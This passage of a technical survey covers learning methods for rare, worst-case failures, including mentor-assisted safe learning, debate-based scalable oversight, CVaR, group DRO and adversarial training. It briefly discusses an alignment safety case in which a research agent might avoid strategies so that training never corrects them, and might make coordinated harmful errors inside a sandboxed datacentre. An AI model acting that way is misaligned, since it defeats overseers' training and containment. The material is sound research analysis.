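| 69 | 0.91 | 952,000 |

With 13 dimensions, reducing the regret term to 0.01 would take $10^{54}$ rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle under its assumptions, but these rates give no useful assurance for a system that processes text or images.

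Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to settings where actions permanently change what happens next and the learner must also earn a high reward. They defend local generalisation with the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good encoding of the inputs would place the two spots far apart. The learner would need only a way to measure how far a new input is from those it has asked about, not the encoding itself. This is still a demanding requirement, because two medical records may differ by one line about an allergy, and a learner that judged them similar would prescribe the wrong drug without asking.

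The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the learner becomes nearly as safe as the mentor but no safer, and the mentor must answer before the learner acts. If no mentor is available, a learner may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study this option when losses have no upper limit. They show that a learner that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret from that one action. Their cautious algorithm acts only on inputs near those where its existing policy is known to work, and its average regret approaches zero for any fixed input distribution. But declining must itself be safe, which it isn't for a car in the middle of a motorway. And if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero.

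### The remaining share of bad answers

Both retraining and asking for help need someone who can recognise a good answer. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supplying accurate feedback on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. One proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a prover answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. An estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover picks one claim to pursue and earns a reward for correctly identifying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until the two systems reach a claim that a person can check.

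This design addresses arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate. For example, a dishonest prover might claim that a huge number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them may be infeasible. In earlier forms of debate, the opponent had to identify the faulty range and would lose because it couldn't. Here the estimator can spread its doubt over all the ranges, and the prover gains little because it can't find the flaw either.

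Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when the prover commits to a strategy first and neither system can gain much by changing its own, the prover answers more than a $1-5\varepsilon$ share of questions correctly. The two main conditions are that the prover can answer every smaller claim in some valid breakdown of the question, and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most $p$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $sp$, for a fixed number $s$. A corrected definition of stability fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

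Each condition may fail on at most a share $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$ of questions, where $d$ is the depth of the breakdown. With $s=4$, $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 2.4 questions in a million. If every condition meets this limit, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct. That still allows nearly 50,000 wrong answers in a million, and the theorem does not limit how harmful they are.

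*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of guarantee in an argument for deploying an AI research agent. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time before the developer resets the datacentre. Debate training lowers the agent's error rate, and continued training during deployment keeps it below a chosen $\varepsilon$. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error could be as harmful as a competent adversary could make it. The datacentre's limits must therefore be strong enough that errors at a rate of $\varepsilon$, even coordinated ones, cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

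They acknowledge large gaps in the argument from continued training. Gradient descent may not reach the required equilibrium in realistic time, and a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. They don't yet know how to rule this out. In high-stakes settings, they say, the argument fails because a few errors could do great harm before the next update.

One proposal for the agent's final research paper is to repeat the debate several times and use the paper only if it passes every time. If each check independently missed a flaw 1% of the time, all three of three checks would miss it one time in a million. But the theorem's error rate is a share of questions, not the chance of error on each repeat, so the system may miss the same flaw every time.

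AISI lists the remaining $\varepsilon$ of cases as an open problem and asks whether developers can restrict what a system can do in them. One idea is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Another is to let the system decline unsafe or low-confidence requests. But declining removes the system's responses to the hardest inputs from the training data, so the overseer learns least about the cases where errors are most likely.

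## Giving more weight to the hardest examples

Continual retraining still minimises an average loss, and a rare failure has little effect on that average unless its own loss is very large. A developer can instead minimise one of several objectives that lie between the mean and the maximum loss, all of which give extra weight to examples or groups with high losses.

### Between the mean and the maximum

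Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It is a standard measure in finance, where it describes how badly an investment does in its worst outcomes. Training programs use this form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the excess above it. For a fixed $\eta$, the whole expression is an ordinary average, so a program can adjust $\eta$ and the model together using a few examples at a time.

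Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 990 cases and a loss of 5 on the other 10. Its mean loss is 0.149. The worst 5% are 50 cases, the 10 hard ones and 40 easy ones, so $\eta = 0.1$ and the mean excess is $0.01 \times 4.9 = 0.049$. The CVaR is $0.1 + 0.049/0.05 = 1.08$. A second model has a loss of 0.2 on the 990 cases and 1 on the other 10. Its mean is higher, at 0.208, but its CVaR is only 0.36. Minimising the mean therefore selects the first model, while minimising CVaR selects the second.

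Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write CVaR as a maximum over weights on the $n$ examples:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{where}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

CVaR is the highest average loss that a change in the mix of examples can cause if no example becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. With $\alpha = 5\%$, that factor is 20. For the first model, the general bound of 20 times the mean loss is 2.98, while CVaR gives the exact maximum, 1.08.

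The exponentially tilted loss has no cutoff. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define it with a parameter $t$, the tilt:

$$L_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the mean, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the maximum. Each example's influence on training is proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. In the first model, with $t=1$, a hard case has $e^{4.9}\approx 134$ times the influence of an easy one. The ten hard cases together have 58% of the total influence, instead of 1%.

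The worst-group loss is the largest average loss of any group, so it depends on how the developer draws the groups. It is 5 if the ten hard cases form their own group, but 0.59 if they belong to a group of 100.

| Objective for the first model | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.149 |
| Tilted loss, $t = 0.1$ | 0.163 |
| Worst group, with the hard cases in a group of 100 | 0.59 |
| Tilted loss, $t = 1$ | 0.95 |
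| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.08 |
| Tilted loss, $t = 10$ | 4.54 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 5 |
| Maximum | 5 |

Lowering the maximum loss usually raises the average loss. For a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that as $t$ increases from zero, the maximum loss of the best solution never rises and its mean loss never falls. They also use negative tilts, which reduce the influence of high-loss examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they corrupted 80% of the training labels, and a tilt of $-2$ raised test accuracy from 28% to 46%. An example can have a high loss because it is hard or because its label is wrong, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. With a positive tilt, the mislabelled examples therefore get the most weight in training.

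For outright failures, CVaR adds less than it seems to. Under the zero–one loss, Zhai and colleagues show that a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input has

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\text{mean loss}}{\alpha}\right\}$$

CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, no classifier can have a better CVaR than the one with the lowest error rate. If a model fails on one input in a million, its CVaR for the worst 5% is one in 50,000, and halving either figure halves the other. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of objectives that take the worst case over reweightings of the data. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) extends the point to graded scores. If all the imperfect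 runs together are rarer than $\alpha$, changes in CVaR are proportional to changes in the mean. Training on CVaR can still change what a model learns, because networks train on smooth losses such as cross-entropy, but a developer worried about one failure in a million gains little from using a 5% tail.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) avoids very small tails by using groups that the developer names in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for large networks. It rewrites the largest group loss as a maximum over group weights $q_g$ that are nonnegative and sum to 1:

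$$\min_\theta \max_{q}\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. All $m$ groups start with equal weight. At each step the program picks a group, draws an example $(x,y)$ from it, and multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y)}$$

It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1, and takes a step on the model's parameters in proportion to the group's new weight:

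$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Suppose one of four groups has a loss of 2 and the others have a loss of 0.1. With $\eta_q = 0.01$ and constant losses, the high-loss group's weight would rise from 25% to 69% after 100 draws from each group. As training reduces that group's loss, its weight stops growing and another group may overtake it. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

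Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images include only 56 of waterbirds on land, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. They trained ResNet-50 in three ways: with standard settings, with a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty on large parameters (which stops the network from fitting every example), and with early stopping (which ends training before the fit is perfect). The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

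| Training | Waterbirds, plain average | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, plain average | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and 0.7 points on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The networks had already learned almost every training example, including those in the rare groups. If the loss on every example is zero, every weighted average is zero too, so changing the weights has no effect on training. The network's remaining errors are on new examples from the rare groups, which the training loss does not measure.

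With the stronger penalty, the network can't fit every example, so it must again trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. Plain averaging puts the errors in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. On Waterbirds, training accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% under plain averaging but stayed at 97.5% under group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Under plain averaging, the penalty cut worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

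Small groups still had the largest gap between training and test performance, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group of size $n_g$, choosing $C$ by trial. This pushes training to fit small groups more closely. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Sampling every group equally often is simpler than group DRO and gave much of the same benefit on Waterbirds and CelebA. In a wider search over settings, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below plain averaging at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling uses fixed weights, so it can't adjust when one group turns out to be harder to learn than another. Even the best CelebA model misclassified one in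 nine images from its worst group, so although group DRO reduced the largest group-average loss, the maximum zero–one loss on a single image was still 1.

### Why weights lose their effect

Equal sampling is a form of importance weighting, which trains on one distribution $D$ as if the examples came from another distribution $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\,\ell\right]$$

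The identity is exact when $D$ covers every input that $Q$ does. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether such weights change what a network learns. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect of most weights was indistinguishable from no weighting. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time.

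Their explanation starts from a 2017 theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier already labels every training example correctly. Its cross-entropy loss on an example at distance $m$ from the decision boundary is then roughly $e^{-sm}$, where $s$ is the overall size of the parameters. A weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\,(m - \log w / s)}$$

Multiplying the loss by 256 is equivalent to moving the example closer to the boundary by $\log 256/s \approx 5.5/s$. Training can always lower the loss by making the parameters larger, so $s$ keeps growing and the shift shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the boundary depends only on where the examples lie.

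An $\ell_2$ penalty stops $s$ from growing, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect, although developers often treat the two methods as interchangeable. They thought the $\ell_2$ penalty was an awkward remedy because it makes the effect of a weight depend on an unrelated setting that nobody knows how to choose.

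Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained these observations formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves a stronger result for regression (predicting numbers) with linear models and very wide networks. Any reweighting scheme that reaches zero training error ends at the same model as plain averaging from the same starting point, even if the scheme changes the example weights during training, as group DRO does. Regularisation, such as an $\ell_2$ penalty, helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data significantly worse.

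Group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds with standard settings doesn't fit this account neatly, because the network classified every training image correctly. One possible reason is that the theorems describe training that never ends. Another is that ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, a rescaling of internal signals that also preserved some effect of the example weights in Byrd and Lipton's tests. But the same network gained nothing on CelebA, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

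### A game between a sampler and a learner

A developer can also treat every example as its own group, which makes the worst-group loss the maximum loss over the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler minimise this maximum through a game between a learner and a sampler whose objective is to make the learner's loss high. In each round the sampler draws one of the $m$ training examples and the learner updates its parameters on it. Half the time the sampler draws uniformly, and otherwise it draws in proportion to each example's weight, which it increases whenever the learner gets that example wrong.

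Suppose the learner makes at most $C$ mistakes on any sequence of examples, however the sampler chooses them. Let $R_T$ be the sampler's regret after $T$ rounds: the extra loss it would have inflicted by drawing the single hardest example every time. Then

$$\max_{i}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_i(\theta_t) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i_t}(\theta_t) + \frac{R_T}{T} \;\le\; \frac{C + R_T}{T}$$

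where $i_t$ is the example drawn in round $t$. A good sampling rule makes $R_T/T$ small, so after enough rounds the learner's successive versions have a low average loss on every example. Once that average is below one half under the zero–one loss, most versions are right on each example, and a majority vote among them makes no training errors. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that a random selection of versions, whose number grows only with $\log m$, is enough with high probability.

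AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, works in the same way. It trains a series of weak classifiers, raises the weight of the examples that each one gets wrong, and combines the classifiers in a weighted vote. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe their method as an online version of AdaBoost. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games implies that some weighted vote classifies every training example correctly if and only if, for every weighting of the examples, at least one available classifier has a weighted error below one half. Two identical images with opposite labels violate this condition, because every classifier has a weighted error of one half when each image has half the weight.

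Zhai and colleagues apply the same idea to CVaR by capping each example's weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. Their final model picks one of several classifiers at random for each input. For example, five classifiers might each be 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every example. A random pick then has at most a 20% chance of error on any example, so the CVaR of the worst 10% falls from 1 for any single classifier to 0.2. The expected number of failures is unchanged, and more examples now have some chance of failing. A majority vote of the five would get every example right.

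Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested their method on face detection, with 246,000 training images. It reached zero training errors after about 30 passes. Ordinary training still had an error rate of 0.13% after 14,000 passes, because by then only one example in 769 was still useful for training. On new images, the method more than halved the average error, from 0.35% to 0.14%, but it still failed on about 38 of some 27,000 images, so the maximum loss on new data was 1. The test also favoured the method, because they had first removed every image that an earlier network labelled wrongly. With mislabelled images in the data, the method needs extra safeguards. In one of their worked cases, a single mislabelled example requires about 4,600 correctly labelled rare ones to keep the chance of problems below 3%.

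Fitting the training data perfectly can still help a model on rare cases. For example, a detector trained on typical photographs might accept a watermelon as a face because it is oval and has marks like eyes. Suppose typical images leave 16 possible rules, which differ only in which of four features they require, and each of the 15 wrong rules fails on at least an eighth of rare images. The chance that any wrong rule fits all of $r$ rare training images is at most $15\times(7/8)^r$, which falls below 1% at $r=55$. A rule that fits 55 such images is then almost certainly right on all the others. But if rare images are one in a million, the developer needs about 55 million examples to collect 55. The calculation also assumes a short list of candidate rules that includes the right one, and nobody has such a list for a large network.

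### Worst-group training of language models

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts group DRO to language models that learn mathematics by trial and error. The method groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so nobody has to label the groups, and problems change group as the model improves. It gives exponentially more weight to groups with a high average loss. This approximately minimises a tilted loss over groups, which exceeds the worst-group loss by at most $\log B/\eta$, where $B$ is the number of groups and $\eta$ is a sharpness setting.

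On the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with an existing form of group DRO, and 39.6% with the new one. Panaganti and colleagues call this a toy study. The main gains they report, of 9% to 13%, are relative improvements in an average measure, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts.

The weights also aren't always largest for the problems the model fails most often. The training method samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, however large its weight. Late in training, most of the weight was on problems that the model had solved at least once in roughly 60% to 90% of recent sets of eight attempts. This weighting may be an efficient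 way to raise average ability, but it doesn't target the worst case.

Other work applies CVaR to a model's answers. The objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) covers the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, so it penalises a model that usually answers well but occasionally terribly. It does not put extra weight on prompts that the model always answers badly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports that CVaR and tilted objectives improved results on the worst quarter of cases when a model learned from human preferences. That quarter was 25 of 100 samples, far too few to measure rare failures.

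### Failures outside the sample

All these methods multiply the losses of examples that the developer already has. Zhai and colleagues formally require that any event with zero probability in the data also have zero probability in the reweighted, worst-case distributions. The methods therefore cannot increase the loss of a group that has no training examples.

If a model fails on one input in a million, a training or test sample of 10,000 inputs will almost always contain no failures. The zero–one loss is then 0 on every example, so the mean, CVaR, tilted loss, worst-group loss and maximum are all 0.

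Because language models generate their own training answers, developers can also change how those answers are sampled. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a model's ordinary samples may carry almost no signal about its worst outputs, because it produces them so rarely. It proposes training a separate sampler that produces bad outputs more often, so that the main model gets more updates on its rare failures. The sampler searches for bad answers to a given prompt. It does not search for prompts that lead to bad answers, which the paper leaves to adversarial attacks.

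## Adversarial training against small perturbations

Adversarial training makes new examples, whereas reweighting only changes how much each existing example counts. At every step, a program alters the training images so that the current network does as badly as possible on them, and the network then trains on the altered images. In most of this research, the program can make only small changes to pixel values.

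### One training step

The aim is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, which minimises the average, over images, of the maximum loss that any permitted change can cause. The inner maximum is an attack on the network and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For the attack they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting climbs the loss despite its name. From a random point near the original image $x$, the program repeats

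$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon = 8$ levels out of 255 and took seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel that was originally 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If its random starting point is 117 and brightening it keeps raising the loss, it goes through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127 and stops at 128. After the seventh step, the program updates the network's parameters on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example. The network is different the next time the same image comes up, so the program attacks the image again from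 a new random point.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a specified attack alters them. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later methods have improved on the 45.8% figure. Adversarial training also required a large network. Small networks sometimes gave every image the same label, even though they could be trained successfully in the ordinary way.

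### What justifies the update

The update treats the altered image as fixed, even though the worst alteration depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the maximum loss over the permitted changes to one image. If a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x+\delta^*, y)$$

The theorem requires a closed and bounded allowed set and a loss whose slope in $\theta$ varies continuously. Neural networks have kinks that violate the second condition, but training almost never lands on one. More seriously, $\delta^*$ must be the true maximum, and PGD may stop at a lower peak. Mądry and colleagues reply that the update still lowers the loss against an adversary confined to a region where that peak is the highest point. This result is much weaker because it doesn't cover the rest of the allowed set.

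Mądry and colleagues' evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum comes from restarting it 100,000 times on each of a few images. The peaks it found were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to a higher peak. Higher peaks may still exist, as they acknowledge.

Even training on an exact worst-case perturbation may not reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations tie for the worst, with losses of $1+\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $1+\theta_1-2\theta_2$ near the current parameters $(0,0)$. A gradient descent step on the first loss, with step size $\eta$, moves the parameters to $(-\eta,-2\eta)$. The first loss falls to $1-5\eta$, but the second rises to $1+3\eta$, so the maximum rises however small the step is. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*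 gives a counterexample of this kind to Mądry and colleagues' corollary that any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss.

The remedy is to combine the tied gradients. In the example, the average of the two gradients is $(1,0)$, and a step against it lowers both losses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a fuller statement of Danskin's theorem that covers ties for convex losses, where every weighted average of the tied gradients is a valid slope. But as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out, infinitely many perturbations may tie, so a program can only approximate the best combination. Ties are likely to arise during training, because lowering the worst loss eventually brings it level with the next worst.

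### A case with an exact maximum

For a linear classifier the attack needs no search. The classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and predicts the class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ from the sign of the total. Its margin on an example is $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is right. If an adversary may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst choice moves each one by the full amount in the harmful direction:

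$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose an example of class $+1$ has one strong feature of value 1 and weight 1, and 100 weak features of value 0.1 and weight 0.1. The margin is $1 + 100\times0.01 = 2$. The absolute weights add up to 11, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the adversary can reduce the margin by 2.2, to $-0.2$. A classifier that ignores the weak features starts with a margin of 1, which the adversary can reduce only to 0.8. The weak features increase the margin on unaltered examples but lower it under attack, because a change of 0.2 turns each value of 0.1 into $-0.1$.

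Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore penalises the sum of absolute weights. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse gradient descent under this penalty. If some linear classifier stays correct under every permitted change to every training example, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin. After $t$ steps, the error in direction is of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. For one of their examples, this is roughly 0.19 after a million steps and about 0.12 after a trillion.

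They also prove that no constant step size guarantees a low loss after a fixed number of steps $T$ on every such dataset. Their proof uses one example with a large feature and $16T^4$ tiny ones. The attack makes a positive weight on a tiny feature increase the loss overall, so an update pushes the weight below zero, and the next update pushes it back. Each weight adds little to the loss, but for $T=100$ there are 1.6 billion of them. In ordinary training on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step, and large steps can speed this up. The example in the proof is so extreme that the theorem is weak evidence about real images, but the theorem rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence. In their experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10, the curvature of the loss declined late in adversarial training but usually settled near a fixed level in ordinary training.

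### The cost in accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues add noise to an example like the linear one. The strong feature matches the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ weak features is a normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, so it is nearly useless alone when $\eta$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$, the average of the weak features has mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right more than 99.99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.08 can reverse the sign of the mean, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong.

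After the attack, a typical example of class $+1$ has a strong feature for $+1$ and weak features for $-1$, which makes it indistinguishable from the 5% of $-1$ examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels those rare examples correctly must get the attacked ones wrong, and the attacked ones are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered examples therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In a linear version of the problem, adversarial training finds the classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. More data does not remove this conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy. In the paper's experiments, though, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, because the altered images served as extra data.

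TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, makes the trade-off adjustable. It divides robust error into ordinary mistakes and boundary errors, which are correct answers that a permitted change can flip. Its loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x,y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ gives the network's class probabilities and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the answer stable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. TRADES reached 83.3% ordinary accuracy and 49.0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Plain PGD training reached 83.8% and 46.3%, and ordinary training 94.9% and 0%.

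Several replies dispute that the conflict is inherent in real tasks. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' example does not produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature was already wrong, all the evidence after the attack favours the other class, and the classifier is arguably right to change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes are well separated in standard datasets. If images from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some classifier gives every permitted version of each image the right label, though training on a limited sample may not find it.

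In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape between two classes. They compare the most robust boundary with the Bayes boundary, which makes the fewest ordinary errors. Under smoothness conditions on the data, the distance between the two is at most of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. They describe Tsipras and colleagues' theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the new bound applies as $\varepsilon$ shrinks while the data stay fixed. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the averaging classifier is still 99.9% accurate if the adversary is limited to 0.01 instead of 0.08.

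The conflict is therefore unavoidable only when the permitted changes can erase the evidence for the right label. A change of 8 levels out of 255 rarely does this to a photograph, since people can still recognise it. Much of the lost accuracy on images probably comes from limits on data, networks and training, but removing those limits may take very large amounts of data and computation. For finite data, the result of Morris and colleagues requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3 and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 13 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is more than $10^{19}$ examples, ignoring constants.

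Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, blame the training objective. They measured how much each attack changed the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Successful attacks changed the scores less than failed ones did, the opposite of what happens after ordinary training. They conclude that adversarial training makes the network insensitive to perturbations of the hardest images instead of moving the decision boundary away from them, and they propose training the network so that its scores change steadily along each perturbation. The measurement also fits the simpler explanation that those images were close to the boundary before the attack, so a small change in scores was enough to misclassify them.

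### When the attack is too weak

PGD needs several gradient computations per training step, so a cheaper method is attractive. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in one step:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

This is the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but it can be a very bad substitute for the worst case in a large neural network, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show.

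| Training | Unaltered images | After FGSM | After 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise FGSM's alterations. It had no resistance to PGD. A network trained on single-step attacks may also resist PGD for many passes through the data and then lose nearly all its resistance within one pass.

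An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce that bound either by making the network more robust or by making the attack less effective, and the training loss doesn't show which has happened. In the second case, called *gradient masking*, harmful inputs still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 50 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But changing many pixels from 74 to 76 changes their rounded values from 50 to 100, which could easily change the classification.

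An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In this example, the attacker could replace the rounding with a smooth curve when computing gradients, then test the resulting image on the real network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) addresses this problem. According to Wang and Liu, most early alternatives to adversarial training, such as denoising the input or adding randomness, relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks could get past these defences.

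An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that the usual formulation is fundamentally flawed because the attacker and the defender both optimise a surrogate, typically cross-entropy, instead of the classification error. Suppose a model assigns three classes, the correct one first, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 under one perturbation and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 under another. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, which has a cross-entropy of 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second causes a misclassification.

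One of Zhang and colleagues' networks, trained on random noise with extra weight on the worst samples, kept 33% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack but scored 0% against a 20-step attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss. A developer who had tried only PGD would have thought the network moderately robust. Testing with several attacks lowers the risk of this mistake, but only a proof covering every permitted change to the input removes it.

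### Robustness to other kinds of change

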